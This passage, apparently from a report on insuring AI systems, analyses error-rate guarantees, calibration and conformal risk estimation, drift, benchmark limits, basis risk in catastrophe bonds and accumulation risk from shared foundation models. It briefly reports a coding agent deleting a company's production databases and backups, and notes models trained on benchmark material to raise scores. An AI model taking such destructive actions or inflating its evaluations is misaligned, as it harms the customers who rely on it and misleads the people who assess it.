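
The first row shows why this insurance normally covers only errors above the expected rate. The vendor already knows its model will make about 400 errors. If it insures them all, it pays $466,000 to get back $400,000 in an average year, and it has less reason to reduce them. The uncertain part is much smaller, since even in the worst 5% of years the model makes only about 100 more errors than expected.

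A sensible insurer would charge more than $750 for the last policy, however, because the calculation depends on next year's cases resembling the tested ones. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the true error rate rises to 6%. At that rate, the policy would pay for about 100 errors, or $100,000, so the expected payment increases from $330 to roughly $10,000. When the threshold is this far above the tested rate, the insurer is mainly covering the risk that the error rate rises after testing.

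### Luck in the measured error rate

Luck matters more when the parties can check only a few outcomes. Take a guarantee of 5% and a contract that measures the error rate on 1,000 checked cases, paying if there are more than 50 errors. A system with a true rate of 4% should pass, and one with a true rate of 6% should fail. If errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each wrong result:

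| True error rate | Wrong result | Chance with 1,000 cases | Chance with 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | The contract pays although the system meets the guarantee | About 5% | Less than one in a million |
| 6% | The contract doesn't pay although the system misses the guarantee | About 10% | About one in 100,000 |

With 1,000 cases, the better system's measured rate has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, so it can easily cross a one-point margin by chance. With 10,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 points.

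The cost of a false alarm depends on how the contract pays. If it pays a fixed sum of $1 million, the 4% system triggers the full payment through bad luck in one period out of 20. If it pays for each excess error, a false alarm costs little, because a 4% system that exceeds the limit usually does so by only three or four errors. Another reason to link the payment to the size of the shortfall, Berger told Emerj, is that it discourages customers from exaggerating a failure. Vendors also lock in the model's predictions so that nobody can change them once the outcomes are known.

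An insurer could protect itself by paying only when the measured rate exceeds 6.1%. A system with a true rate of exactly 5% would exceed that about one time in 20. The insurer would almost never pay for the 4% system, but it would also fail to pay for the 6% system more than half the time. With 1,000 cases, moving the trigger to help one party hurts the other. Only checking more cases helps both, and that can be expensive when each check requires a laboratory test or a specialist's opinion.

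Errors also tend to occur in batches, for example when a data feed breaks. The measured rate then varies more than the binomial distribution implies, and 10,000 cases may contain much less information than the table assumes.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

A model may receive new inputs every day, but it often takes much longer to learn whether its outputs were correct. Two papers by Munich Re researchers and academic colleagues study how to estimate a model's failure rate from a limited set of cases with known answers and a larger set without them.

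Many classification models attach a probability to each answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are correct, so that 90% of the answers with a probability of 90% are right. An insurer could estimate a calibrated model's error rate by averaging the predicted chance of error over all new inputs. But models are often overconfident. If only 80% of the answers with a probability of 90% are right, the insurer would expect half as many errors in that group as actually occur.

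*An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to correct the probabilities. Histogram binning groups cases by stated confidence and replaces each group's stated confidence with the observed frequency. Isotonic regression does the same but chooses the groups from the data. Platt scaling adjusts all the probabilities with one smooth formula.

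They also tested a method based on conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. One of Munich Re's guarantees covers estimates of battery health. If a model estimates the health of 1,000 batteries it was not trained on, and 90% of the estimates are within 1.5 points of the true value, then the true value for the next battery should also be within 1.5 points of its estimate about 90% of the time. The method doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other shape.

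A guarantee poses the question the other way around. The contract fixes the range, perhaps plus or minus 2 points, and the insurer wants to know how often the truth will fall outside it. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, call their answer inverse conformal prediction. Berger is one of the co-authors. If 40 of the 1,000 estimates were off by more than 2 points, their general formula gives a failure rate of

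(40 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 4.1%.

The added case is the next battery. To keep the estimate cautious, the formula counts it as a failure. A simplified formula in the paper's appendix leaves this case out of the numerator and gives 40/1,001, slightly below the observed 4%. With either formula, the method does little more than carefully count past failures when the range is fixed and the data don't change. It becomes more useful when the range varies or the mix of cases changes.

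Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true failure rate. They used four types of model and 100 to 1,000 records, and repeated each test 100 times. On average, the method slightly overstated the risk in every setting, which is the safer mistake for an insurer. The simplest version, which sets aside some records for calibration, gave estimates that varied most. A version that retrains the model once for each record, with that record left out, gave estimates closest to the true rate. Its mathematical guarantee is weaker because the true failure rate can in theory be twice the estimate, though nothing like that happened in the tests. These results are averages over many trials, whereas an insurer prices a particular model once.

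Ghandwani and colleagues used real images from five public collections, with subjects ranging from everyday objects to flowers and places. They used eight neural networks of four types and several simpler models. They calibrated each method on 20% of the held-out images, compared its estimate with the error rate on the other 80%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| Method | Accuracy of the estimate | Did it understate risk? |
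|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected probabilities | Best for a few networks, unreliable for several simpler models | Sometimes |
| Histogram binning | Best on the two collections with the most categories | Rarely, except with few calibration images |
| Isotonic regression | Often accurate | Usually |
| Inverse conformal prediction | Generally best on the three smaller collections, too cautious on ImageNet | Rarely or never |

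No method performed best in every test. Ghandwani and colleagues conclude that the conformal method never understated risk, but for one image collection, CIFAR-100, they claim this only for most models. Unlike the 2023 regression method, the classification version has not been proven to err on the cautious side. However, it needs no tuning and still performed well with fewer calibration images, whereas isotonic regression was half as accurate on one collection with 2,500 images as with 7,500.

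The comparison omits the simplest method, which is to measure the model's error rate on the calibration images. Because the splits were random, that estimate would have been right on average. With 10,000 images and a 25% error rate, its standard deviation would be about 0.4 percentage points. The more complicated methods would be more valuable if new inputs differed from the calibration set, but Ghandwani and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

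### When future cases differ from past ones

All these estimates assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. No one could then tell from a case itself whether it came from the test or from later use. The next error has the same chance as the past ones of being unusually large only if this assumption holds.

Drift breaks this assumption. Write X for a case's inputs, such as a borrower's income and occupation, and Y for the true outcome, such as whether the borrower repays. P(X) describes how common each type of case is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is for a given type. Prosiegel's slides distinguish two kinds of change:

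- Covariate shift: P(X) changes but P(Y|X) doesn't. The model sees a different mix of cases.
- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes. The same type of case now leads to different outcomes.

Suppose a lending model misjudges 2% of salaried borrowers and 10% of self-employed borrowers. In the test, 75% of borrowers were salaried, so the error rate was 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. The lender then advertises to freelancers, and half of its borrowers are now self-employed. The error rate within each group stays the same, but the overall rate rises to 6%, above a 5% guarantee.

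An insurer that knows the new mix can correct for this by giving each past case a weight, w(x) = new P(x) / old P(x), so that the old data represent the new population. Here the weights are 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, for salaried borrowers and 0.5/0.25, or 2, for the self-employed. Reweighting the old errors gives the correct 6%. Because the weights depend only on inputs, the insurer can calculate this before any new loan has matured.

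Now suppose the mix stays at 75/25, but higher interest rates increase the model's error rate among self-employed borrowers from 10% to 18%. The overall rate is again 6%. But because applicants look the same as before, every weight is 1 and the corrected estimate stays at 4%. Only new outcomes can reveal the problem. One of the aiSure claims that Berger described arose this way.

Singh and colleagues tested reweighting on mixes of cases increasingly different from the original. All the methods worked when the shift was small. When it was large, the unweighted methods understated the risk on average, while the weighted ones remained conservative but gave widely varying estimates. The experiment favored reweighting because the researchers supplied the exact weights, which an insurer would have to estimate. Reweighting also cannot help with a type of case absent from the old data. If the test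 had included no self-employed borrowers, there would be no errors on them to reweight.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki consider how long a contract should last if a model steadily deteriorates. Renewal costs money for retraining and new checks, but waiting lets the risk build up. If the cost of the added risk grows steadily at a rate s and each renewal costs C, the best interval is √(2C/s), so quadrupling the renewal cost only doubles the interval. In their mammography example, a model whose discrimination parameter decays at 10% a year should be renewed after about 25 months when used for screening. At 60% a year, the interval falls to less than 12 months. The formula suits gradual decline but not sudden changes, such as the appearance of a new type of fraud.

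### Choosing a decision threshold by its worst losses

An error rate also gives every mistake the same weight. Many models produce a score and flag a case when the score passes a decision threshold. This threshold is separate from the error rate that triggers an insurance payment. Lowering the decision threshold catches more cancers or frauds but raises more false alarms. Vendors often choose the threshold that maximizes accuracy.

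Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki instead choose the probability threshold for flagging a patient that minimizes the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios. If a false alarm costs K and a missed case costs L, the model should flag a patient when the probability of disease exceeds K / (K + L). Their method takes K and L from the worst scenarios. In breast cancer screening, they estimate that a missed cancer costs 10 times as much as a false alarm on average but 82 times as much in the worst scenarios. The model should therefore flag a patient at a probability of about 1/83, or 1.2%. Under a rule that maximizes accuracy, it would flag a patient only if cancer was more likely than not.

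They compared three rules in simulations of 50,000 screening and 6,000 diagnostic examinations a year. Cancer was present in 0.8% of the screening examinations and 15% of the diagnostic ones.

| Setting and rule | Patients flagged | Cancers caught | Worst-case loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: maximize accuracy | 0.01% | 1% | 77% |
| Screening: minimize average loss | 0.8% | 16% | 51% |
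| Screening: minimize worst-case loss | 15.9% | 67% | – |
| Diagnosis: maximize accuracy | 12% | 61% | 297% |
| Diagnosis: minimize average loss | 37% | 86% | 74% |
| Diagnosis: minimize worst-case loss | 71% | 98% | – |

These results show a weakness in guarantees that count only the overall error rate. A screening model that flagged nobody would be wrong only 0.8% of the time, so it would meet a guarantee of at most 1% errors while missing every cancer. The model with the lowest worst-case loss is wrong in almost 16% of cases, nearly all of them false alarms. An insurer that set premiums by the overall error rate alone would charge more to insure this safer model. A contract that weighted each error by the loss it causes would avoid this.

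The percentages come from 1,000 simulated cost scenarios, not from claims against AI systems. They include harm to patients only when it leads to a paid claim, which the simulation assumes happens for 2% of missed cancers, so the rule that minimizes average loss can allow 84% of cancers to be missed in screening. According to figures that Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki cite, ordinary American screening catches about 86% of cancers (5.1 of every 5.9). The thresholds are useful for managing liability but would be poor medical policy.

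Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose that insurers make the safer threshold a condition of cover and check compliance using decision logs that record each score and the threshold in force. In their simulation, insurance with this condition has negative value for a screening company that already minimizes its average loss, because the extra follow-up examinations cost more than the reduction in extreme losses saves. They therefore suggest letting some companies keep their own thresholds at a different premium.

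### Language models and agents

The methods above work best when a model makes the same kind of decision many times and the right answers eventually become known. A language model's output is open-ended, so it has to be graded before errors can be counted. Munich Re suggests comparing a numerical representation of an answer's meaning with that of the expected answer, since two correct answers may share few words. Grading adds its own errors. If a language model is wrong 2% of the time and an automated grader misjudges 3% of answers in either direction, the measured error rate is about 4.9%, so the model could breach a 4% guarantee mainly because of the grader.

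For some risks, the insurer can create its own test cases. Munich Re proposes simulating many attempts to extract private data from a model and using the success rate to estimate how often leaks will occur. This method needs no claims data, but the estimate may be wrong if real attackers use other methods or try more or less often.

Frequent updates are harder to handle because each new version of the model makes different mistakes. Even if neither P(X) nor P(Y|X) changes, the old errors no longer describe the system under guarantee. Users also give better models harder work. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that pace, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. They conclude that statistical models based on past claims will always lag behind.

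Ed Pocock's *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a June 2026 paper from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, argues that benchmarking would have to change significantly before underwriters could rely on the scores developers report for each new version. One reason is saturation, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that a test barely separates them. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives two of Gallagher Re's examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test.

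Small samples make saturation worse for an insurer. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 98% means about three failures, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 5%. The expected cost of claims could differ more than tenfold across that range, even if customers' tasks were exactly like the benchmark's.

Gallagher Re said that developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable in use. High-scoring models can still invent facts or decide similar cases inconsistently. The broker wants evaluators to test systems in operation, with real inputs, under attack and after each update, according to Global Reinsurance.

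Gallagher Re also worried that developers might withhold their strongest models from outside testers, as Anthropic first did with its Mythos model. Pocock told Global Reinsurance that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." This is too strong for the contracts discussed here, because an insurer that guarantees a company's claims-handling agent needs to test that agent and can do so through the company's own access to the underlying model. Restricted access is a bigger problem for an insurer that wants to compare models or predict how an update will behave.

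Trout and colleagues make the fullest case that live performance tests can substitute for claims data. They break expected loss into severity, probability and usage. Insurers can estimate severity from similar accidents that didn't involve AI and from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system cause harm. They can estimate the probability of failure from performance tests under normal conditions, and the number of chances to fail from records of the customer's AI use. Unlike an industry's average claims record, performance tests measure the customer's own system, including its safeguards, and insurers can repeat them every quarter.

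Trout and colleagues' figures show how quickly old claims data could become misleading. Each year between 2023 and 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled while their index of usage grew by about 350%. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by around 80% over the two years, so a premium based on the 2023 frequency would have been about five times too high by 2025, if severity had stayed the same. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and think the worst incidents are becoming more costly.

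Live tests handle frequent updates well, but they still assume that the test tasks are exchangeable with the customer's real ones. The insurer can check that assumption by drawing test tasks from the customer's logs and comparing predicted failures with actual ones each quarter. Testing also costs money. Risk & Insurance reports that one run of a broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, or nearly $20,000 a year if repeated quarterly. That is a minor expense for a policy with a $25 million limit but probably too much for a small business buying basic cover.

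Rare, expensive failures are the hardest to price. If an agent completes n independent test tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 failure-free tasks, for example, it could still be about 1%. To show that an agent deletes a customer's database less than once in 10,000 tasks, the insurer would need about 30,000 failure-free tasks, and would have to repeat the tests after any update that might change the result.

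## Basis risk: when the payment and the loss differ

An insurer can estimate an error rate well and still sell a contract that pays the wrong amount, because the error rate is only a proxy for the customer's loss. Basis risk is the risk that a trigger-based payment differs from the policyholder's actual loss. The policy may pay too little or nothing after a loss, or it may pay more than the loss, even when there was none. Insurance Journal's *Rethinking Basis Risk in Structured Insurance Solutions* (2025) uses the example of hail cover. If hailstones smaller than the agreed size damage a building, the owner receives nothing. The same policy could pay a car dealer who had moved every car indoors before the storm.

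Policyholders pay for both forms. They go uncompensated in the first, and their premiums fund the unneeded payments in the second.

### Hurricanes Beryl and Melissa

In 2024, Jamaica bought $150 million of hurricane cover from the World Bank, which funded it with a catastrophe bond. Investors in such a bond lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs. The trigger uses a grid of 19 boxes over the island and nearby waters, which the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes for the successor bond. Each box has a threshold for a storm's central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. If a storm's central pressure is below a box's threshold as it crosses that box, Jamaica receives at least 30% of the cover, and more for lower pressures.

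*Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, Xuan You's 2026 article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, compares how the bond responded to two hurricanes. Beryl passed south of Jamaica in July 2024 and caused significant damage. Insurance Journal reported that it crossed six of the 19 boxes, but its pressure was not low enough in any of them, so the bond paid nothing. Melissa made landfall in October 2025, and nine days later the bond's calculation agent confirmed a full payout of $150 million.

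Jamaica's bond did not pay out after Hurricane Beryl, which You treats as a case of basis risk. Conor Meenan disagrees in *Hurricane Beryl*. The bond's trigger was set for losses expected about once in 42 years, but Beryl was roughly the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years, so Jamaica can expect a storm that bad about once every five years. Meenan does calculate that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometers farther north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. He puts the government's costs at $85 million to $200 million. Jamaica had other money available, including $26.9 million from a Caribbean insurance pool and a $207 million credit line.

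The credit line is weaker evidence than the rest because Jamaica would have had to repay it. But Meenan is right that the bond covered only rare disasters. An indemnity policy with an equally high deductible would also have paid nothing. Whether the bond failed by not paying for Beryl depends on which losses Jamaica meant to insure.

The payout for Hurricane Melissa also fell far short of the loss. It covered less than 2% of the physical damage, which the World Bank (2025) estimated at $8.8 billion, or 41% of Jamaica's annual output. The trigger worked, but the payout limit was far below the damage.

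A 2019 earthquake in Peru came closer than either hurricane to producing a payment without a loss. It had a magnitude of 8.0 but struck a sparsely populated part of the Amazon, and its depth of almost 110 kilometers reduced the damage, according to Artemis. Peru still received $60 million from its catastrophe bond, the World Bank (2021) reported. The earthquake did damage homes and infrastructure, but the payment depended on the earthquake's magnitude, location and depth rather than on a count of damaged buildings.

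Lowering a trigger makes it less likely that a storm like Beryl will cause damage without a payout. The Bretton Woods Project (2024) quotes a report for the V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries, that criticized the conditions of Jamaica's 2024 bond as rigid. George Richardson of the World Bank replied that bonds with lower thresholds would pay more often and attract fewer investors. Jamaica's 2026 bond has a 3.86% chance of paying each year, compared with 2.34% for the 2024 bond, though some of the difference may come from a change of risk modeler. Investors in the 2026 bond receive a risk margin of 6.75% a year on $200 million of cover, or $13.5 million, against expected payouts of about $5 million. At these prices, a country that lowers its trigger pays considerably more than it can expect to receive in extra payouts.

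### Why an index misses the largest losses

Lopez and Thomas (2023), in *Parametric insurance for extreme risks*, put the two forms of basis risk into mathematical terms. Let X be the actual loss and x₀ the smallest loss the buyer wants covered. Let θ be the measured parameter, such as air pressure or an error rate, and t₀ the level at which it triggers payment. A good parameter keeps two probabilities close to 1:

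- π₊ = P(θ ≥ t₀ | X ≥ x₀), the chance of a payment when there is a serious loss
- π₋ = P(θ < t₀ | X < x₀), the chance of no payment when there isn't one

When serious losses are rare, even a π₋ slightly below 100% can make false alarms a large share of payments. Suppose a serious loss occurs in 2% of years, π₊ is 80% and π₋ is 98%. The contract correctly pays in 1.6% of years and pays without a serious loss in 1.96%. More than half of its payments are false alarms, and a fifth of serious losses go unpaid.

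Lopez and Thomas then ask how the gap between loss and payment changes as losses grow. They start with losses and payments that follow normal distributions, where extreme values are very rare. The average gap still widens for larger losses, but a parameter that correlates strongly with the loss can keep the gap small.

Many catastrophe and cyber losses have heavy tails, which means that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The chance of a loss above t then falls roughly as t^(−1/γ), where a larger γ means a heavier tail. If γ is 0.5, losses twice as large are a quarter as common, and if γ is 1, they are half as common. Lopez and Thomas prove that if the loss X has a heavier tail than the payment Y, then for large enough s

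E[X − Y | X ≥ s] ≥ c × s,

where c is a positive constant. The average shortfall among losses above s therefore grows at least in proportion to s, and a stronger link between parameter and loss cannot stop that growth.

In an idealized case, the parameter ranks losses perfectly, so a larger loss always receives a larger payment. The payment then grows as the loss raised to the power γ_Y/γ_X. If γ_X is 0.8 for losses and γ_Y is 0.4 for payments, that power is one half, and a contract that pays $1 million on a $1 million loss would pay only $10 million on a $100 million loss.

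An insurer can avoid this only if the payment's tail is as heavy as the loss's and extreme values of the parameter coincide with extreme losses (tail dependence). An error rate can't exceed 100%, so for a fixed number of decisions, a payment per excess error is capped, even though the harm from a single error has no such limit.

The number of records stolen in a data breach is a more promising parameter, because it can be extremely large. Lopez and Thomas discuss a 2014 formula that estimates a breach's cost from that number, and a version that they and a colleague refitted after some very large breaches. The table applies both formulas to three sizes of breach.

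| Records stolen | Cost under the 2014 formula | Cost under the refitted formula | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2.4 million | $2.8 million | – |
| 1 million | $79 million | $38 million | $39 million |
| 50 million | $1.5 billion | $360 million | $350 million |

The formulas nearly agree on a small breach but differ by a factor of four on the largest. An insurer that checked the 2014 formula only against ordinary breaches would have had little warning that it would badly overpay on huge ones.

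In their simulation, Lopez and Thomas drew the number of stolen records from a heavy-tailed distribution and calculated the payment from it. They based the actual loss on a related quantity with a slightly heavier tail, then varied how strongly the two moved together. The gap between payment and loss grew roughly in proportion to the loss in every version. Tail dependence reduced the shortfall, which was otherwise about as large as the loss itself.

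The simulation assumes the difference in tails, so it shows how much damage such a difference would do, but not that real breaches behave this way. A test on 1,133 real floods gives weaker support. Lopez and Thomas predicted each flood's cost from the country and the number of people affected, and found the costliest floods hardest to predict, though errors measured in dollars would tend to grow with the size of the flood anyway.

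A trigger can match a buyer's ordinary losses closely for years and then fail to match the worst one. A long record of accurate small payments is therefore little evidence that the policy will pay accurately in a catastrophe.

### Hard cases for AI triggers

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Suppose a similar agent performs 100,000 actions a year under a contract that guarantees an error rate of at most 1%, and makes 900 ordinary mistakes. Deleting the databases would count as one more error and bring the rate to 0.901%, so the contract would pay nothing because the rate is still under 1%.

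A severity clause could fix this by paying whenever an agent destroys data that the company can't restore within, say, a day. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) suggests what to record for such a clause: whether the agent can write, delete or execute, how far the damage could spread, and how well the company can undo it. The paper matches 10,036 of 10,037 public cyber incidents to at least one of its categories of loss, but categories that broad would fit almost anything, and the paper warns that the match doesn't predict how often agents will cause claims. The clause would require detailed logs and expose the insurer to a rare, large loss that it cannot yet price. A fixed payment could also be far from the company's actual loss, since the same deletion might ruin one company and only inconvenience another.

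A system can also cause harm that its metric doesn't measure. A fraud model might catch 98% of frauds, as promised, while wrongly blocking most customers from one region. The contract could add a second metric for wrongly blocked customers, but each added metric raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of five independent metrics has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold through sampling error alone, the chance that at least one does is 23%. Extra metrics cover only the harms that someone foresaw. A liability policy can cover unforeseen harms, but only after an injured party makes a claim.

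A model's score can fall without anyone losing money. Suppose a model sorts a bank's complaints into two queues, and its accuracy drops from 97% to 90%. If the same team handles both queues, the mistakes cost almost nothing, yet a pure parametric contract would pay in full. Requiring proof of loss would prevent this, but it would also require the investigation that the trigger was meant to avoid. A less expensive fix is to weight each error by the money at stake. This works for missed frauds but not for misrouted complaints, which have no obvious dollar value.

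The hourly outage cover described earlier can overpay in a similar way. A customer that switched to another provider within minutes would still collect $100,000 for a seven-hour outage. The insurer could instead base payment on the customer's own downtime, but then it would have to rely on the customer's records. That change would also weaken the customer's incentive to keep a backup, because the original contract pays the same $100,000 whether or not the customer switches, so the customer keeps everything it saves by switching. The overpayment may be worth tolerating when the sums are modest.

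The opposite mismatch, a loss without a payment, is more serious for customers. If a provider stays online but its model gives worse answers, an outage trigger would pay nothing. Leung and colleagues warn that outages and withdrawals of model versions may not correspond closely to insured losses, which also makes it harder to find a bond trigger.

People can also tune a system to the metric. Suppose a model processes 10,000 insurance claims under a guarantee of at most 3% errors. It gets 2% of the 9,000 simple claims wrong and 20% of the 1,000 difficult ones, so its overall error rate is 3.8%. The vendor then sends 700 difficult claims to the customer's staff and leaves them out of the count. The measured rate falls to 2.6%, which meets the guarantee, even though the model has not improved and the customer now pays staff to process those 700 claims.

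Customers who are compensated when the model performs poorly have an incentive to make its measured performance worse. They can send it harder cases or dispute correct answers. The contract could fix the mix of cases, count every claim the model declines to handle as an error, and have an outsider check a secret random sample. But outside checks are expensive, and a vendor that can't see the sample has more reason to dispute the result. Counting declined claims as errors would also penalize the model for handing uncertain cases to a person, which may be the safest option.

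### Combining triggers with assessed losses

One hybrid contract pays the assessed loss, but only if a trigger is crossed. Munich Re's cover for generative AI works this way, requiring both damage and a shortfall in performance. In the earlier example, with serious losses in 2% of years, this design would eliminate false alarms and cut the share of years with a payment from 3.56% to 1.6%. It would still not cover the fifth of serious losses that never cross the trigger. A severity clause for destructive actions would cover some of those, and the assessment would keep payments under that clause close to the actual damage. The insurer could speed up part of the payment by making it when the trigger is crossed and paying the rest after the assessment.

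*Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2025) studies a hybrid for losses too large for an ordinary policy. If the loss is below a threshold, the insurer pays the assessed amount. If data available soon after the event indicate a larger loss, the insurer instead pays an amount calculated from those data. For example, a company might receive its assessed loss after a small AI failure, but a payment based on duration and the number of affected transactions after a large one.

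This differs from the earlier advice from Lopez and Thomas, who suggested parametric cover for most losses and special treatment for large claims, because the two papers address different constraints. Lopez and Thomas were concerned that policyholders would be disappointed after a severe loss. Lopez and Nkameni assume that insurers won't offer full indemnity above the threshold, so the alternative to an imprecise extra payment is a policy that stops at its limit, and the extra payment can easily be better than none.

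Lopez and Nkameni found that their hybrid outperformed a capped indemnity policy in simulations and on data for American tornado losses. They judged contracts by the share of the loss covered, with a penalty for higher premiums. This measure suits losses nobody expects to insure in full, but it gives little weight to the dollar size of the shortfall after an extreme event. The method also needs past cases that record both the loss and the index, which they acknowledge are hard to collect for new risks. Insurers have far fewer such records for AI failures than for tornadoes.

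### No recorded drift in 3,054 incidents

Performance triggers mainly target drift, yet *Coverage Without Casualties?*, the companion study that Leung and colleagues cite, recorded no cases of it. Insurers may be covering a problem that rarely hurts anyone, or incident databases may be missing it.

The incidents are far from a random sample, so a count of zero doesn't put drift's true share below about 0.1%, as it would in a random sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and so miss unreported cases. Court records don't fill the gap because, as Trout and colleagues point out, many suits settle privately or take years to resolve.

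Even visible failures enter the databases unevenly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.123 between autonomous vehicle incidents in the public AI Incident Database and the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such vehicles. If a database captures car crashes this poorly, it has little chance of capturing a lending model whose decisions slowly get worse. Someone who did report that model might describe the visible result, such as unfair rejections, without knowing that drift was the cause.

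Drift has caused insured losses, including one of the two aiSure claims that Berger described. He described it in 2024, so the loss probably predates the study period. One claim doesn't show that drift is common, but it makes missing records a better explanation for the study's count of zero than an absence of drift.

The study is more persuasive about deepfake fraud, which is frequent but which few products explicitly cover. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI recorded $893 million in AI-enabled fraud losses in the United States in one year. That figure includes more than deepfakes, and older crime policies may pay for some of it, but victims noticed and reported these losses. Leung and colleagues caution that incident data can't establish how often policyholders will claim or how much the claims will cost. They want regulators to help collect insurers' claims records. For drift,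 the most useful records would show how often models crossed their thresholds and how much each crossing cost the customer.

### Gaps in ordinary policies

Supporters of parametric insurance reply that ordinary policies have basis risk too. The Insurance Journal article on basis risk lists deductibles, exclusions, ambiguous wording, poor claims handling, and sublimits (lower limits for particular kinds of loss). Any of these can leave a policyholder with less than it lost or expected to receive. Kenneally's *Artificial Insurance* examined conventional insurance across 15 categories of AI risk and found significant gaps in coverage, which the new AI exclusions will widen.

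A buyer should therefore compare a trigger contract with the policies it could get, since none of them covers every loss in full. But an indemnity policy, within its terms, pays more when the assessed loss is larger, and a customer who thinks the insurer has misread an exclusion can negotiate or sue. If a parametric contract guarantees an error rate of at most 1% and the rate is correctly measured at 0.901%, the customer receives no payment and has nothing to dispute, however large its loss.

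A buyer can also find an exclusion by reading the policy, but a trigger's weaknesses often become visible only when someone tests it on particular events. You's recommendation is that actuaries run plausible scenarios through the trigger and show buyers where the payout would differ from the loss. For an AI agent, those scenarios should include a deleted database and a gradual rise in the error rate.

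## Why failures of a shared model do not average out

Besides the basis risk in each contract, an insurer needs to know how many contracts could pay in the same year. Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once, and AI insurers face it because so many of their customers depend on the same few foundation models. When losses are independent, as with shop fires, selling more policies makes the average loss per policy more predictable. But if most customers use the same model, selling more policies only increases the total loss when that model fails.

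### What correlation does to a pool

Suppose an insurer has n policies. The loss on each has a variance of σ², and every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated losses and 1 for losses that always move together. The variance of the total loss adds up n individual variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

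As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks toward zero but ρ does not change, so the variance never falls below ρσ², however many policies the insurer sells. Losses from separate causes tend to offset one another across customers, but a shared cause pushes everyone's losses in the same direction.

The average loss on n independent policies has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the loss on one policy. If each pair of policies has correlation ρ, the average loss on n policies varies as much as the average on n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, a number that can't exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 1%, a pool of any size is therefore no steadier than 100 independent policies.

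The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss across policies that each have a 1% yearly chance of paying $10 million. Each policy has an expected yearly loss of $100,000, with a standard deviation (σ) of about $995,000.

| Number of policies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $140,000 | $540,000 |
| 1,000 | $31,000 | $104,000 | $530,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $530,000 |

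### A provider event in numbers

Insurers can't tell from the variance alone how bad the worst years are, so they also model the causes of losses. In a common-shock model, one random event raises the chance of loss on many policies at once.

An insurer with 1,000 of the $10 million policies expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the claims are independent, the 1-in-200-year loss is 19 claims, or $190 million.

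Now suppose some of the same risk comes from a provider event, meaning a fault, outage, change or withdrawal at one foundation model provider that affects many customers at once. The event has a 0.8% chance of occurring each year and makes 600 of the 1,000 policies pay in full, which adds 0.8% × 600 × $10 million = $48 million to the expected loss. If each policy also has a 0.52% chance of paying for unrelated reasons, that adds $52 million, so the total is still $100 million. This example gives the correlation of about 0.285 in the table.

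In more than 99% of years, this insurer has about five claims instead of ten and looks more profitable than its rival with independent risks. But the event has a 0.8% chance of happening in any year, which is higher than the 0.5% chance that defines a 1-in-200-year loss, so the insurer's 1-in-200-year loss falls in a year with an event and is about $6 billion.

If investors want 8% a year on the capital needed beyond expected claims, the cost per policy is:

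| Pool | 1-in-200-year loss | Capital per policy | Yearly cost of capital per policy | Premium before running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent policies | $190 million | $90,000 | $7,200 | $107,000 |
| 10,000 independent policies | $1.26 billion | $26,000 | $2,100 | $102,000 |
| 1,000 policies with a provider event | $6 billion | $5.9 million | $472,000 | $572,000 |
| 10,000 policies with a provider event | $60 billion | $5.9 million | $472,000 | $572,000 |

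Customers in all four pools have the same expected loss, but those exposed to the provider event pay more than five times as much. A tenfold increase in pool size saves about $5,000 a policy when failures are independent, but it saves nothing when the pool is exposed to the provider event.

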